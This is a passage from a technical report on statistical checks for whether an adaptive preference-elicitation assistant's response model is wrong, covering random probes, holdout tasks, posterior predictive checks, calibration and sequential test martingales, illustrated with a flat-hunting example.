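The estimate of β, situational confidence and K all depend on which questions the system asked. Bobu and colleagues wanted more diverse input but left open how to get it. A simple way is to draw some questions at random from the decisions that the system will have to predict. These questions, called random probes, test the model's predictions. Sloman and colleagues recommend adding "exploratory" trials, though they don't say how many. In their simulations, learners predicted better from random queries than from adaptive ones when the model was wrong.

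### Scoring a probe

The designer first has to specify which decisions matter. For the flat-hunter, these might be choices between flats currently on the market, rather than between all possible combinations of rent and commute. The designer then reserves a share of the questions, such as one in five, for pairs drawn at random from those flats. The assistant picks the other questions by EIG as before.

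Before she answers each probe, the assistant records the probability that she will choose each flat. Afterwards it calculates accuracy and log loss. Accuracy is the share of probes on which she chose the flat with the higher predicted probability. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the flat she chose.

Neither score means much until the assistant compares it with what the model expected. If the likelier flat has a probability of 0.8, a correct model will be right 80% of the time, and the expected surprise is the entropy of the prediction, 0.72 bits. Suppose the first five probes go like this:

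| Probe | Probability of the likelier flat | Did she choose it? | Surprise (bits) | Expected surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.88 | No | 3.06 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.80 | No | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.79 | 60% | 1.34 | 0.68 |

The third probe is the choice between the quiet flat and the cheaper, closer one. The accuracy is lower than the model predicted, but a correct model would miss at least two of these five probes 29% of the time. The total log loss gives more reason to suspect the model, because the misses included a fairly confident prediction. A correct model would produce a log loss this high only about 5% of the time.

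### Why the draw is random and the score comes first

Drawing test questions at random lets the score represent decisions that the system never asked about. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that a system can estimate its average loss without bias from unevenly chosen questions if it knows each question's probability of being chosen and none of these probabilities is zero. If the system never draws certain questions, the estimate leaves out their share of the loss. Suppose one flat is both cheaper and closer in a tenth of the decisions that matter. EIG with a fixed β never selects those pairs, so the assistant's errors on them would not affect a score based on EIG's questions, however many it asked.

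Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this sampling bias from overfitting bias, which arises when a system tests a model on data the model has already learned from. The flat-hunter's choice of B on the first question had a surprise of 1 bit. After learning from that answer, the assistant would give B a probability of 0.76, and the surprise would be only 0.4 bits. If she had picked A instead, the assistant would give A a probability of 0.76 after the update. Scoring answers after the update would therefore make the model look fairly good whichever option she chose.

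### Keeping probes out or learning from them

Once it has scored a probe, the system can leave the answer out of the posterior for good, or it can learn from it.

If the assistant leaves the probe answers out when fitting its model, each probe uses up a whole question. In a session of 20 questions with one probe in five, the assistant would learn from only 16. But it can then use the four probes to test the final model, which will make the recommendation, or to compare that model with one that includes quiet, because neither was fitted to them. If the designer uses the probes to choose between several models, the winner's score will overstate its performance, and checking it will require new probes.

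If the system learns from each probe after scoring it, the only expected information lost is the difference in EIG between the probe and the best available query. Each score then measures the model as it stood when the person answered, so the average score is not the final model's accuracy. The scores still fairly test the response model, because if it is correct, they will match their expected values on average at every stage.

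Leaving the probe answers out of learning also complicates the statistics. Suppose the assistant asks its first question twice as a probe and does not learn from either answer. It predicts B with a probability of 0.5 both times. Under the model, the chance that she picks B twice is 38%, not the 25% found by multiplying the two predictions, because both answers depend on the same θ. A person with unusual preferences can therefore cause a run of misses even if the model is correct, and a test that treats the probes as independent will raise too many false alarms. If the assistant learns from the first answer, its second prediction accounts for this dependence.

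Learning from the probes is therefore the better default for detecting a wrong model during a session, while keeping them out is better for comparing finished models. Market researchers sometimes do both in turn. Orme (2015), in *Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies*, suggests checking the model against the reserved answers and then adding them to the data for the final estimates so they aren't wasted.

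### How many probes it takes

Suppose the model expects to be right 80% of the time but is right only 70% of the time. The designer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. The number of probes needed is approximately

n = [ (1.645·√(0.8·0.2) + 0.842·√(0.7·0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7) ]² ≈ 109

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much a single result varies when the model is right and when it is wrong. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of probes needed.

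| Actual accuracy, when the model expects 80% | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 419 |
| 70% | 109 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 50% | 13 |

If one question in five is a probe, 109 probes would require a session of 545 questions. A session with ten probes can detect only very large errors. To keep false alarms below 5%, the system can raise an alarm only if the model gets five or fewer probes right. A model with 70% accuracy would trigger that alarm only 15% of the time, so passing the test is weak evidence that the model is correct.

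### Pooling and log loss

Combining probes across people who share the same response model can provide enough of them. Twenty-two people with five probes each would provide 110. However, the combined result does not identify which people the model fits poorly. If the accuracy is 50% for one person in five and 80% for everyone else, the overall accuracy is 74%, and detecting that drop from 80% takes about 294 probes, or 59 people. The result also comes too late to help the people who answered the probes, though it can be used to improve the model for later users.

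Log loss can also reduce the number of probes, but only for some errors. If the likelier option has a predictive probability p, the difference between the actual and the expected surprise is

w·(p − c), where w = log₂(p/(1−p))

Here c is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Log loss therefore counts the same hits and misses as accuracy, but gives more weight to confident predictions. The weight w is 4.2 at p = 0.95 and only 0.9 at p = 0.65. If every prediction has the same probability, the weights are equal and log loss has no advantage over accuracy.

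Suppose half the predictions have a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, so the model's expected accuracy is again 80%. Each of the two errors below reduces the actual accuracy to 70%.

| Error | Probes needed using accuracy | Probes needed using log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 75% of the confident predictions, not 95% | 99 | 30 |
| Right on 45% of the less confident predictions, not 65% | 88 | 405 |

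Log loss is much better at revealing confident mistakes, such as those a missing attribute causes when one option looks better on every attribute in the model. It is much worse at revealing mistakes near indifference, so it makes sense to record both scores. A single slip on a very confident prediction can dominate the log loss unless the model includes a lapse rate.

### Choosing probes with unequal probabilities

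The system can also favour probes that are likely to reveal errors, then correct the score for having done so. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed this approach for machine learning models whose test data are expensive to label. Suppose the system draws M probes from a pool of N without repeats, and q is the probability with which it chose the m-th probe from those remaining. It multiplies the loss on that probe by

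v = 1 + (N−M)/(N−m) · ( 1/((N−m+1)·q) − 1 )

and averages the results. If every remaining question was equally likely, v is 1. For the first of 20 probes from a pool of 1,000, v is about 0.26 if the question was four times as likely as under an even draw, and 3.9 if it was a quarter as likely. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the loss over the whole pool.

The estimate varies least if q is proportional to the expected loss on each question. But the model being tested can't identify its own confident mistakes, so Kossen and colleagues use a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the first will fail. A flat-hunting assistant could use a surrogate trained on other people's choices and the full text of the listings.

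In their tests on large image datasets, active testing needed between a quarter and half as many labels as random sampling for an equally precise estimate. In one test with little training data, however, choosing test points by the original network's uncertainty did worse than random sampling, while using a simple surrogate of a different type did better than every other method. They also found that mutual information, the quantity that EIG measures, is a poor guide to choosing test points because it ignores noise that contributes to the loss. They gave every point a minimum probability of being chosen so that a bad surrogate can't produce enormous weights.

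The experiments used images and synthetic data, not people's preferences. The model must also stay fixed during testing, as it does in the follow-up *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), so the formula suits probes that the system doesn't use to update the posterior. Even if the same savings applied to preferences, the system would still need between 27 and 55 probes instead of 109.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a simpler scheme, in which the system draws a question at random with probability ε and otherwise uses its normal selection rule. Every question then has a known, non-zero probability, so the system could estimate the loss from all the questions it asks, but those chosen by the normal rule would contribute little. With ε = 0.2, a pool of 1,000 and a session of 20 questions, the first question has a weight of 0.02 if it is the one that EIG favours and 4.9 if it is any other. The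 system therefore loses little by scoring only the randomly drawn questions.

### Holdout tasks in market research

Market researchers have long used a version of this test in conjoint analysis, which estimates from people's choices between products how much they value each feature. The test questions, called holdout tasks, look like any other survey question, but the analyst leaves the answers out of the estimation and uses them to test the predictions.

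Orme works for Sawtooth Software, whose conjoint software includes two holdout tasks by default. He warns that two are probably only enough to reveal a major error. The company's *Lighthouse Studio* manual advises at least five for fine comparisons between models. Orme recommends spacing them evenly through the survey, because people's first answers are the noisiest and they tend to pay more attention to price as they go on. He also describes pooling answers from several versions of the survey. If 600 people are split evenly among four versions, each with three different holdout tasks, the analyst gets 150 answers to each of 12 tasks.

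Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024) provide a typical example in *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*. They asked 278 people about pizza menus and then had each person choose one of 16 menus as a holdout task. Each person received a voucher for a real pizza.

| Survey | Correct predictions of the holdout choice |
|---|---|
| Fixed questions, real consequences | 22% |
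| Adaptive questions, hypothetical | 33% |
| Adaptive questions, real consequences | 49% |

Guessing would be right 6% of the time, so all three surveys revealed something about people's preferences. But these percentages alone don't show whether the response model was right, because that requires comparing each one with the accuracy expected under the model. Which survey did better also depends on the score used. The hypothetical adaptive survey predicted individual choices better than the fixed one, but its predictions of each menu's overall share were off by an average of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the fixed survey.

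Hit rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues list earlier results ranging from 13%, for a choice among 30 snack combinations and a "none" option, to 90%, for a choice among three film-streaming services. Software such as the R package *validateHOT* (Schramm and Lichters, 2025) makes these scores easy to calculate, but the analyst still has to decide what to compare them with.

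Chrzan (2015), in *How Many Holdout Tasks for Model Validation?*, tested whether holdouts can detect a wrong model. He simulated people choosing a tablet, with preferences estimated from real respondents. He made the value of extra memory non-linear and had it interact with another attribute. The wrong model left out both effects. In the main test, 310 simulated people answered ten questions for estimation and 20 holdouts.

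When the omitted effects were medium-sized and there were five holdout questions, the correct model predicted answers better than the wrong one 87% of the time, but the difference was statistically significant only 31% of the time. With 20 holdouts, these figures rose to 97% and 55%. When the effects were small, Chrzan concluded that no practical number of holdouts could reliably identify the correct model. These tests had 310 people answering each question and the correct model available for comparison, and an assistant talking to one person has neither.

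### What holdouts can miss

A model can pass a holdout test because the questions are too easy. Orme gives the example of someone who insists on one brand. If each question includes only one product of that brand, a model that captures only her brand preference will predict her choices perfectly. In a shop, she might have to choose between several products of that brand. Orme therefore recommends holdouts in which some products share the same features.

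A low score can also be misleading, because people answer inconsistently. Orme suggests repeating at least one holdout. If only half the respondents give the same answer twice, a model that predicts half the answers may be doing about as well as possible.

A more fundamental criticism is that holdouts usually have the same format as the other questions. *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, 2022) tracked people's mouse and eye movements as they answered questions about products and about receiving money sooner or later. With more questions, people relied increasingly on shortcuts specific to the task. The measured preferences predicted behaviour outside the task best after as few as seven questions. A holdout near the end of a survey may elicit the same shortcuts as the questions around it, so a model that has learned the shortcuts will pass. The results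 also mean that extra probes can make the measured preferences worse at predicting behaviour outside the task, as well as taking up the person's time.

Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019) show in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that the question format can change the resulting advice. They define scale as the size of people's preferences relative to the noise in their choices, which corresponds to β in this report. In their smartwatch study, the scale estimated from the survey implied that two competing firms should offer different colours. When they adjusted the scale to match a later task that resembled real shopping, it implied that the firms should offer the same colour. They therefore recommend realistic tests that go beyond holdouts.

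Random probes also can't reveal preferences about features they leave out. If a probe shows the flat-hunter only the rent and the commute, she can't reveal that she cares about quiet, even if the assistant chose the pair at random. The probe has to show the whole listing, including the street, the photographs and anything else she would look at before deciding.

### How often to probe, and where

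The system should probe more often when its predictions fail and less often when they succeed. A simple rule compares the expected accuracy of 80% with a lower alternative, such as 60%. Starting from even odds, each miss multiplies the odds of the alternative by 0.4/0.2, or 2, and each correct prediction multiplies them by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The system could start by making one question in five a probe, switch to one in two if the odds rise above 3, and drop to one in ten if they fall below 1/3. From the start, two misses in a row would raise the rate, and four correct predictions in a row would lower it.

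These thresholds are too weak to justify rejecting the model, but a few unnecessary probes do little harm if the system learns from them. The probe rate should never fall to zero, because the person's preferences may change and the early probes may have missed the decisions where the model fails. Changing the rate doesn't bias the scores as long as the system sets it before drawing the next question and still draws every probe at random from the same list.

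The pattern of misses can show where the model fails. The system can group the probes by any recorded feature of the options, even one that the model doesn't use. Suppose the assistant has pooled 40 probes from several people, and each prediction had a probability of 0.8. It was right on 26, when it expected 32. A correct model would do that badly about 2% of the time. The assistant then separates the pairs by whether the two flats are on similar streets:

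| Pairs | Probes | Expected correct | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar streets | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| One main road, one side street | 20 | 16 | 10 |

All the excess misses are in the second group, where a correct model would get ten or fewer right only about once in 385 tries. But the assistant might have tried many groupings before it found this one. With 20 unrelated groupings, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level even if the model is correct. The assistant should use the first set of probes only to identify the suspicious group, then test that group with new probes. It can draw pairs from that group more often, as long as it records the sampling probabilities and reweights the answers when calculating the overall score.

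## Posterior predictive checks and calibration during the session

The assistant used a simple posterior predictive check when it compared its misses on each kind of street with the number a correct model would produce. The general method compares any feature of a person's answers with the same feature in answers simulated from the fitted model. A system can run this check on the answers it already has, without special test questions.

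### How the check works

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, set out the standard version. The analyst chooses a discrepancy, a number that measures one way in which the answers might depart from the model. The system then follows these steps:

1. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
2. Simulate an answer to every question, using the response model's probabilities for that θ.
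3. Calculate the discrepancy for the simulated answers.
4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times, and see where the discrepancy for the real answers falls among the simulated ones.

The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulations with a discrepancy at least as high as the real one. A value close to 0 means that the model rarely produces answers with a discrepancy this high.

The discrepancy can also depend on θ, as with the number of times the person chose the option that θ rates lower. The real answers then have a different discrepancy for each θ, so the system compares the real and simulated values draw by draw. Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting these pairs as well as reporting the p-value, because a plot also shows how large the misfit is. The same simulated answers can be used for any number of discrepancies.

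Suppose the assistant asks the flat-hunter 20 questions, and in each one the closer flat costs €200 more and saves 20 minutes. The questions alternate between pairs where both flats are on quiet streets and pairs where the closer flat is on a busy road. She picks the closer flat in eight of the ten questions where both streets are quiet and in two of the ten where it is on a busy road, which is about what her preferences imply. The assistant's model leaves out the street, so the data it uses are just 10 choices of the closer flat out of 20, and it assigns more than 99% probability to θ = 0.5, although her true weight is 0.7.

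| Discrepancy | Her answers | Average in simulations | Simulations at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the closer flat | 10 | 10 | 59% |
| Choices of the closer flat, first ten questions minus last ten | 0 | 0 | 59% |
| Choices of the closer flat, both quiet minus closer one on a busy road | 6 | 0 | 0.6% |

Only the comparison by street reveals the problem. The fitted model gives every answer a probability of one half, so the total log loss is 20 bits whatever she chooses, and log loss would miss the problem too. The comparison also needs enough answers. With ten questions and the same proportions, 5% of simulations would show a difference at least as large as the one observed.

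### Choosing a discrepancy

Gelman and colleagues argue that virtually all models are wrong, so a check should focus on the features that matter for the analyst's purpose. In their example of estimating a population total from a sample, models that fitted the sample total badly also estimated the population total badly, but could estimate the median very well.

David Draper, in a comment published with the paper, objected that a p-value can't show whether a misfit matters in practice. He also argued that choosing a discrepancy means having some alternative model in mind, even if the analyst never writes it down. The second point helps in designing an elicitation system, because each of the following discrepancies corresponds to a different suspicion about how the response model might be wrong.

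**Intransitive triples.** A person's choices are intransitive if she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Noise alone produces some of these cycles. For example, with θ = 0.7 and β = 2, the model predicts a cycle 5% of the time when she compares three flats on quiet streets, at €1,000 and 60 minutes, €1,200 and 40 minutes, and €1,400 and 20 minutes. Many more cycles than the model predicts would suggest that β is too high, or that the value of a flat depends on what she is comparing it with.

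A missing attribute can make cycles rarer than the model predicts. It doesn't create extra cycles, since someone who cares about quiet can still rank all the flats consistently. Earlier, an assistant that estimated β fitted the flat-hunter's choices with β = 0.39 and θ = 0.58. Those values predict a cycle in 25% of triples like this one, but she would produce one in only 5%. Detecting this difference takes many questions. Ten triples take 30 questions, and finding no cycles in them would still have a 6% chance under the fitted model.

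**Errors on easy queries.** The system counts how often the person rejects an option that the model strongly favours. Too many rejections suggest lapses or something missing from the model. Expected information gain (EIG) with a fixed β rarely selects queries with such a clear favourite, so most of the data must come from random probes.

**Errors by attribute.** The system can group ordinary questions by a recorded feature, as it did with the probes, and compare each group's errors with those in the simulations. This works only if that feature varies across the questions. If the closer flat had been on a busy road in all 20 questions, there would have been no second group to compare.

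A model can correctly predict the number of yes answers and still be wrong about their order. *Posterior predictive checking* gives an example in which a series of 20 yes-or-no results switches between yes and no only once. This would be very unlikely if the trials were independent, as the model assumes, so the check rejects the model. In preference elicitation, a long run of answers that the model predicted wrongly could mean that the person's preferences have changed or that she has stopped paying attention.

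Educational testing has a similar measure for a single test-taker. In *Person fit based on statistical process control in an adaptive testing environment*, Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer proposed using cumulative sums, a technique from industrial quality control. A cumulative sum adds up the differences between the actual and expected answers, so a small but persistent shift eventually produces a large total. In *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (2001), cumulative sums detected misfit more often than other statistics.

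Gelman and colleagues see no need to correct for using several discrepancies, because each one only describes a different aspect of the fit. That is reasonable for an analyst looking at plots, but a system that changes its questions whenever any check fails will often react to chance, as with the many groupings of probes. Repeating the checks after every answer produces still more false alarms.

### Simulating an adaptive session

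In step 2, the system simulates answers to a fixed list of questions, but in an adaptive session, different answers would have led to different questions. The system can either keep the list it used or rerun the selection procedure for each simulated person.

Simulating new answers to the same questions the user was asked takes little computation. It tests whether the response model gives the right answer probabilities for those questions. This works well for discrepancies that add up the difference between each answer and its predicted probability, such as errors by attribute. It can mislead for discrepancies that depend on the order of the answers, because the questions were chosen using the user's earlier answers and the simulated answers had no effect on them.

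For example, suppose θ is known to be 0.5 and the closer flat always saves 20 minutes. In the first question, it costs €200 more. If the person picks it, the system raises the difference to €300, and if she doesn't, it lowers the difference to €100. Either way, her second answer has a 73% chance of being the opposite of her first. Now suppose she picked the closer flat, and the system simulates new answers to the same two questions, at €200 and €300. The simulated answers differ only 50% of the time. Over a whole session, a person who fits the model perfectly would seem to change her mind too often.

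A posterior predictive check can rerun the whole adaptive procedure in simulation. The system draws θ, simulates the first answer, updates a simulated posterior, picks the next question by expected information gain, and continues to the end. These simulations show what complete sessions would look like if the model were correct. The system can therefore check runs and reversals, as well as session features such as how many questions it took to reach a confident recommendation. A failure might come from the response model or from an approximation in the updating, and the check doesn't distinguish between them.

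The discrepancy must also make sense for different lists of questions, so "errors per question" is suitable but "the answer to question 12" is not. The main drawback is computing time, since 1,000 simulated sessions of 20 questions require 20,000 rounds of updating and question selection. This is fast with five values of θ, but it could be too slow if a language model supplies the probabilities.

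Research on person-fit statistics, which measure whether one test-taker's answers fit the model, suggests that a check for misfit needs a reference distribution that applies to adaptive tests. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (1999) note in *The null distribution of person-fit statistics for conventional and adaptive tests* that nobody can classify a pattern of answers as misfitting without knowing the statistic's distribution. In *Exploring new methods to detect person misfit in CAT*, Meijer and van Krimpen-Stoop (2006) proposed new statistics because the distributions of the existing ones do not apply to adaptive tests. The same researchers found an exception in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, where the statistic stayed close to its theoretical distribution even in adaptive tests. That study used questions with more than two possible scores,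 so its result may not apply to a choice between two flats, which has only two possible answers.

### Using the same answers twice

A posterior predictive check uses the same answers to fit the model and to test it. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (Moran, Cunningham and Blei, 2022) explains that this reuse can make the check overconfident about a false model. Earlier work showed that posterior predictive p-values are not calibrated. If they were, a correct model would get a p-value below 5% exactly 5% of the time.

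For example, if θ could take any value, the posterior would move until the model predicted about as many choices of the closer flat as the flat-hunter had made. The simulated totals would then centre on her real total whatever she did, so a check on the total would almost never fail. The comparison by street is much less affected, because no value of θ can make the model predict a difference between the streets.

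The problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows. Gelman and colleagues give an example with 250 observations and a linear model with 200 parameters. A standard test, which measures misfit from the best-fitting parameters, gives a result three standard deviations worse than expected. Measuring misfit from parameters drawn from the posterior gives a result only one standard deviation from the expected value. They point out that the misfit may not affect practical conclusions. Still, the posterior check would be similarly lenient toward a preference model with many attributes and only 20 answers.

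Moran and colleagues use a held-out check, which fits the model to some of the data and tests it on the rest. A system that asks one question at a time can get the same benefit without setting any answers aside, by scoring every answer before the update, as it does with random probes. Let pᵢ be the predicted probability of the likelier option on question i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the person picks that option and 0 otherwise. Then

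Z = Σ(cᵢ − pᵢ) / √( Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ) )

If the model is correct, Z has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The sums can cover all the questions or only one group. For the 20 pooled probes with different streets, where the assistant was right 10 times instead of the expected 16, Z is −3.4.

Scoring before the update also accounts for adaptive selection, because the system chose each question using only earlier answers and its prediction already reflects them. For a simple total like this one, the system doesn't need to simulate other sessions. With only a few answers, though, the distribution of Z is not close to normal, and simulated sessions give a more accurate p-value.

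The disadvantage is that early predictions depend heavily on the prior, which may be wrong for this person. Gelman and colleagues prefer the posterior version partly because it treats the prior as a first guess that the data have replaced. As a compromise, a system can leave the first few answers out of the score.

### Calibration in two live experiments

Predictions recorded in advance can also show whether the model's probabilities are accurate. When a calibrated model assigns an answer a 20% probability, people give that answer about 20% of the time. A reliability diagram tests this by grouping similar probabilities and plotting how often people gave the answers in each group against the group's average predicted probability.

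Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, did this during two live adaptive experiments with 200 participants, using trivia questions about the solar system and American history. The first experiment was meant to measure how much each person knew. The system chose questions by EIG and stopped when no remaining question had a high enough EIG, after 9.9 questions on average. The second experiment was meant to find the questions that best distinguished people with and without a college education, and the system asked each person five questions.

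Before each answer, the system recorded the probability that it would be correct. Halfway through each experiment, the researchers sorted these predictions into eight bins of equal width, from 0–12.5% up to 87.5–100%, and compared them with the results. The predictions matched the answers well in both experiments, but there were small discrepancies:

| Experiment | What the diagram showed | Possible explanation |
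|---|---|---|
| Measuring knowledge | Slightly underconfident: the observed shares were closer to 0 or 1 than the predictions | The model needs a sensitivity parameter, with values above 1 |
| Finding questions that separate the groups | A slightly worse match | Unsuitable priors, or the assumption that the two groups' success rates are unrelated |

The model in the first experiment gave the probability of a correct answer as 1/(1+exp(−(ability − difficulty))). This is the logistic choice rule with β fixed at 1, so a sensitivity above 1 is equivalent to a higher β. In preference elicitation, underconfidence would suggest that β is too low, and overconfidence that it is too high. The diagrams alone can't confirm these changes. Gautheron and colleagues chose the simpler model partly because more complex ones can be hard to estimate when an experiment starts with no data.

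These experiments show that a system can monitor its calibration while collecting answers, but they tested knowledge rather than preferences. Trivia questions have correct answers, and a question that is hard for one person is usually hard for others, so the system could learn about the questions from everyone's answers. The reliability diagrams also pooled the participants. Ten answers from one person would put only one or two in each bin, so a reliability diagram is better suited to checking a response model that many people share than a single session.

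Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the model has the right attributes either. In the 20-question example, the fitted model gives the closer flat a 50% chance every time, and the flat-hunter picks it 50% of the time, so the reliability diagram would look perfect. Separate diagrams for the two kinds of question would show that the flat-hunter picks the closer flat 80% of the time in one kind and 20% in the other.

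### From a failed check to a repair

In *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, Brathwaite (2018) applied predictive checks to discrete choice models, the family that includes the logistic choice rule. He tested a published model of car buying based on a survey of 4,654 households, each of which chose among six hypothetical vehicles that differed in fuel, body type, price, running costs and other attributes.

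For each simulation, Brathwaite drew a set of weights from the range consistent with the data and simulated a choice for every household. The model's overall log-likelihood looked fine, since 52% of the simulated datasets had a lower one than the real data. But the model failed more specific checks. In the real data, 835 households chose a regular car with a running cost of two cents per mile, and 96% of the simulations had fewer such households. The model's probabilities for methanol vehicles were also unreliable.

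His reliability diagrams include curves from the simulated datasets, which show how far chance alone would move the points. He also used marginal model plots, which group the choices by an attribute instead of by predicted probability. The model can leave out that attribute, so the assistant could use such a plot to compare streets.

The plots for sport utility vehicles showed that the model misjudged the effect of price relative to income, particularly near a value of 3. Brathwaite therefore replaced the single straight line for price with two lines that meet at 3. Other errors varied with fuel and body type, so he also let the effects of price, range, running costs and several other attributes depend on fuel and body type.

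| | Original model | Expanded model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights | 21 | 89 |
| Log-likelihood on the data used for fitting | −7,391.8 | −7,311.6 |
| Average log-likelihood on held-out data | −741.2 | −739.7 |
| Simulations with fewer than 835 of the regular cars | 96% | 86% |

The repairs fixed much of the problem with price, but the predictions for methanol vehicles were still unreliable. The repairs also changed the advice one would draw from the model. Brathwaite compared forecasts for a 20% increase in the price of large petrol cars. A more complex model from the original study predicted that large petrol trucks would gain the most market share, while his expanded model predicted the biggest gains for small electric vans and compact gas-powered station wagons.

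This is good evidence that a failed check can suggest a specific repair, but weaker evidence that the new forecast is right, because the improvement on held-out data was small and Brathwaite chose the repairs after looking at the full dataset. He compares predictive checks to a thermometer, which detects a fever but not its cause. The same pattern of errors could come from a missing attribute, a wrong formula for an existing one, or another attribute that varies with it.

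### What the failed check should prompt

For the flat-hunter's assistant, the comparison by street suggests adding a weight for quiet to the model. Fitting this larger model to the same 20 answers by maximum likelihood gives θ = 0.67 and a value of 1.4 for quiet, almost exactly right. As with the probes, the assistant needs new answers to test this repair, because the existing ones suggested it. The difference between streets might also be due to something other than noise, such as older buildings or smaller rooms on the busy road.

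The next question should therefore change only the street. The assistant could offer two similar flats with the same rent and commute, one on a busy road and one on a quiet street. The old model gives each a 50% chance under every θ, so a system that maximises EIG would never select this pair. The flat-hunter would pick the quiet flat 94% of the time. Over five such pairs, she would have a 74% chance of picking the quiet flat every time, compared with 3% under the old model.

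If the new answers support the repair, the assistant can find out how much she values quiet by raising the rent of the quiet flat. She would be indifferent at a difference of about €470 a month, so questions with rent differences of €300 to €600 would measure this value much better than more pairs at the same rent. The assistant should also repeat the original trade-off with both flats on quiet streets, to correct its estimate of how she weighs rent against commuting.

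## Sequential tests that can be read after every answer

A check with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the system runs it once, at a point chosen in advance. Suppose a correct model gives the likelier option a probability of 0.9 on each of 20 questions, and a miss is an answer that picks the other option. If the system counts misses only after the last answer, it will find five or more 4.3% of the time, so raising an alarm at five keeps the false-alarm rate under 5%. If it runs the same 5% test after every answer, it raises an alarm at two misses within the first three answers, three within eight, four within 14 or five within 20. A correct model will set off at least one of these alarms 9.1% of the time. The rate keeps rising in longer sessions, and with no limit on their length a false alarm is eventually certain.

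### Betting against the model

A test that the system can safely read after every answer needs a rival, a second set of predictions for the same questions. Before each answer, the system records the model's predictive probability and the rival's. Afterwards it takes the probabilities that the two gave to the actual answer, pᵢ from the model and rᵢ from the rival, and updates a running product:

W = (r₁/p₁) × (r₂/p₂) × … × (rₙ/pₙ)

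W starts at 1, rises when the rival predicted the answer better and falls when the model did. The system raises an alarm if W reaches 20.

To see why this works, let p be the model's probability for option A and r the rival's. If the model is right, the next factor is r/p with probability p, and (1−r)/(1−p) with probability 1−p. Its average is

p · r/p + (1−p) · (1−r)/(1−p) = r + (1−r) = 1

So W behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one euro and bets against the model at odds that are fair if the model is right. Statisticians call such a product a test martingale. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) traces the idea to the 1939 thesis of Jean Ville, who emphasised the betting interpretation.

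If the model and its prior are right, the probability that the gambler's wealth W ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). For a threshold of 20, that is at most 5%. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as he has 20 euros. The bets are fair, so on average he can't end with more than the one euro he started with. If he reached 20 euros more than 5% of the time, his average would be above one euro. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

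This argument still holds when questioning is adaptive, because the average factor is 1 for whichever query the system asks, even if earlier answers determined that query. The rival can also learn from earlier answers. However, *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that Ville's inequality alone does not justify changing the later experiment or the test martingale along the way. A system that follows EIG throughout makes no such change, because the designer fixed the rule for turning answers into queries before the session. A designer who watches W and then improvises a new rule needs a further argument.

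The five random probes from the flat-hunting example show the calculation. Here the rival is the same model with its log odds halved, which makes every prediction less confident.

| Model's probability for the likelier flat | Rival's probability | Did she choose it? | Factor | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 0.88 | 0.73 | No | 2.25 | 1.66 |
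| 0.60 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | No | 1.67 | 2.54 |

A correct model would produce a log loss as high as hers only about 5% of the time, but W is still far below 20. The sequential test requires stronger evidence because its guarantee also covers every later look.

The system can leave ordinary questions out of W, as in this table, because that is the same as using the model's own predictions for the rival on those questions. But the system must update the model after every answer, including answers to the probes. Otherwise, the average factor is no longer 1 and the 5% limit may not hold.

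### How quickly it works

Suppose the person picks the likelier option with probability f. The natural logarithm of W then changes on each answer by an average of

f · ln(r/p) + (1−f) · ln((1−r)/(1−p))

If the model predicts 0.9 but the true probability and the rival's prediction are both 0.7, ln W rises by an average of 0.7 × (−0.251) + 0.3 × 1.099, or about 0.154, per answer. An alarm requires ln W to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 20 answers on average. The exact average is slightly higher because the answer that triggers the alarm usually carries W past the threshold.

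| Model | Truth | Rival | Average change in ln W | Answers needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.154 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.071 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.030 | No steady growth |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.028 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.082 | 36 |
| 0.5 | Any | 0.5 | 0 | Never |

The rival only has to be closer to the truth than the model is. With a rival that predicts 0.8, the test takes four extra answers. But a rival that overcorrects to 0.4 is further from the truth than the model, so W tends to shrink even though the model is wrong.

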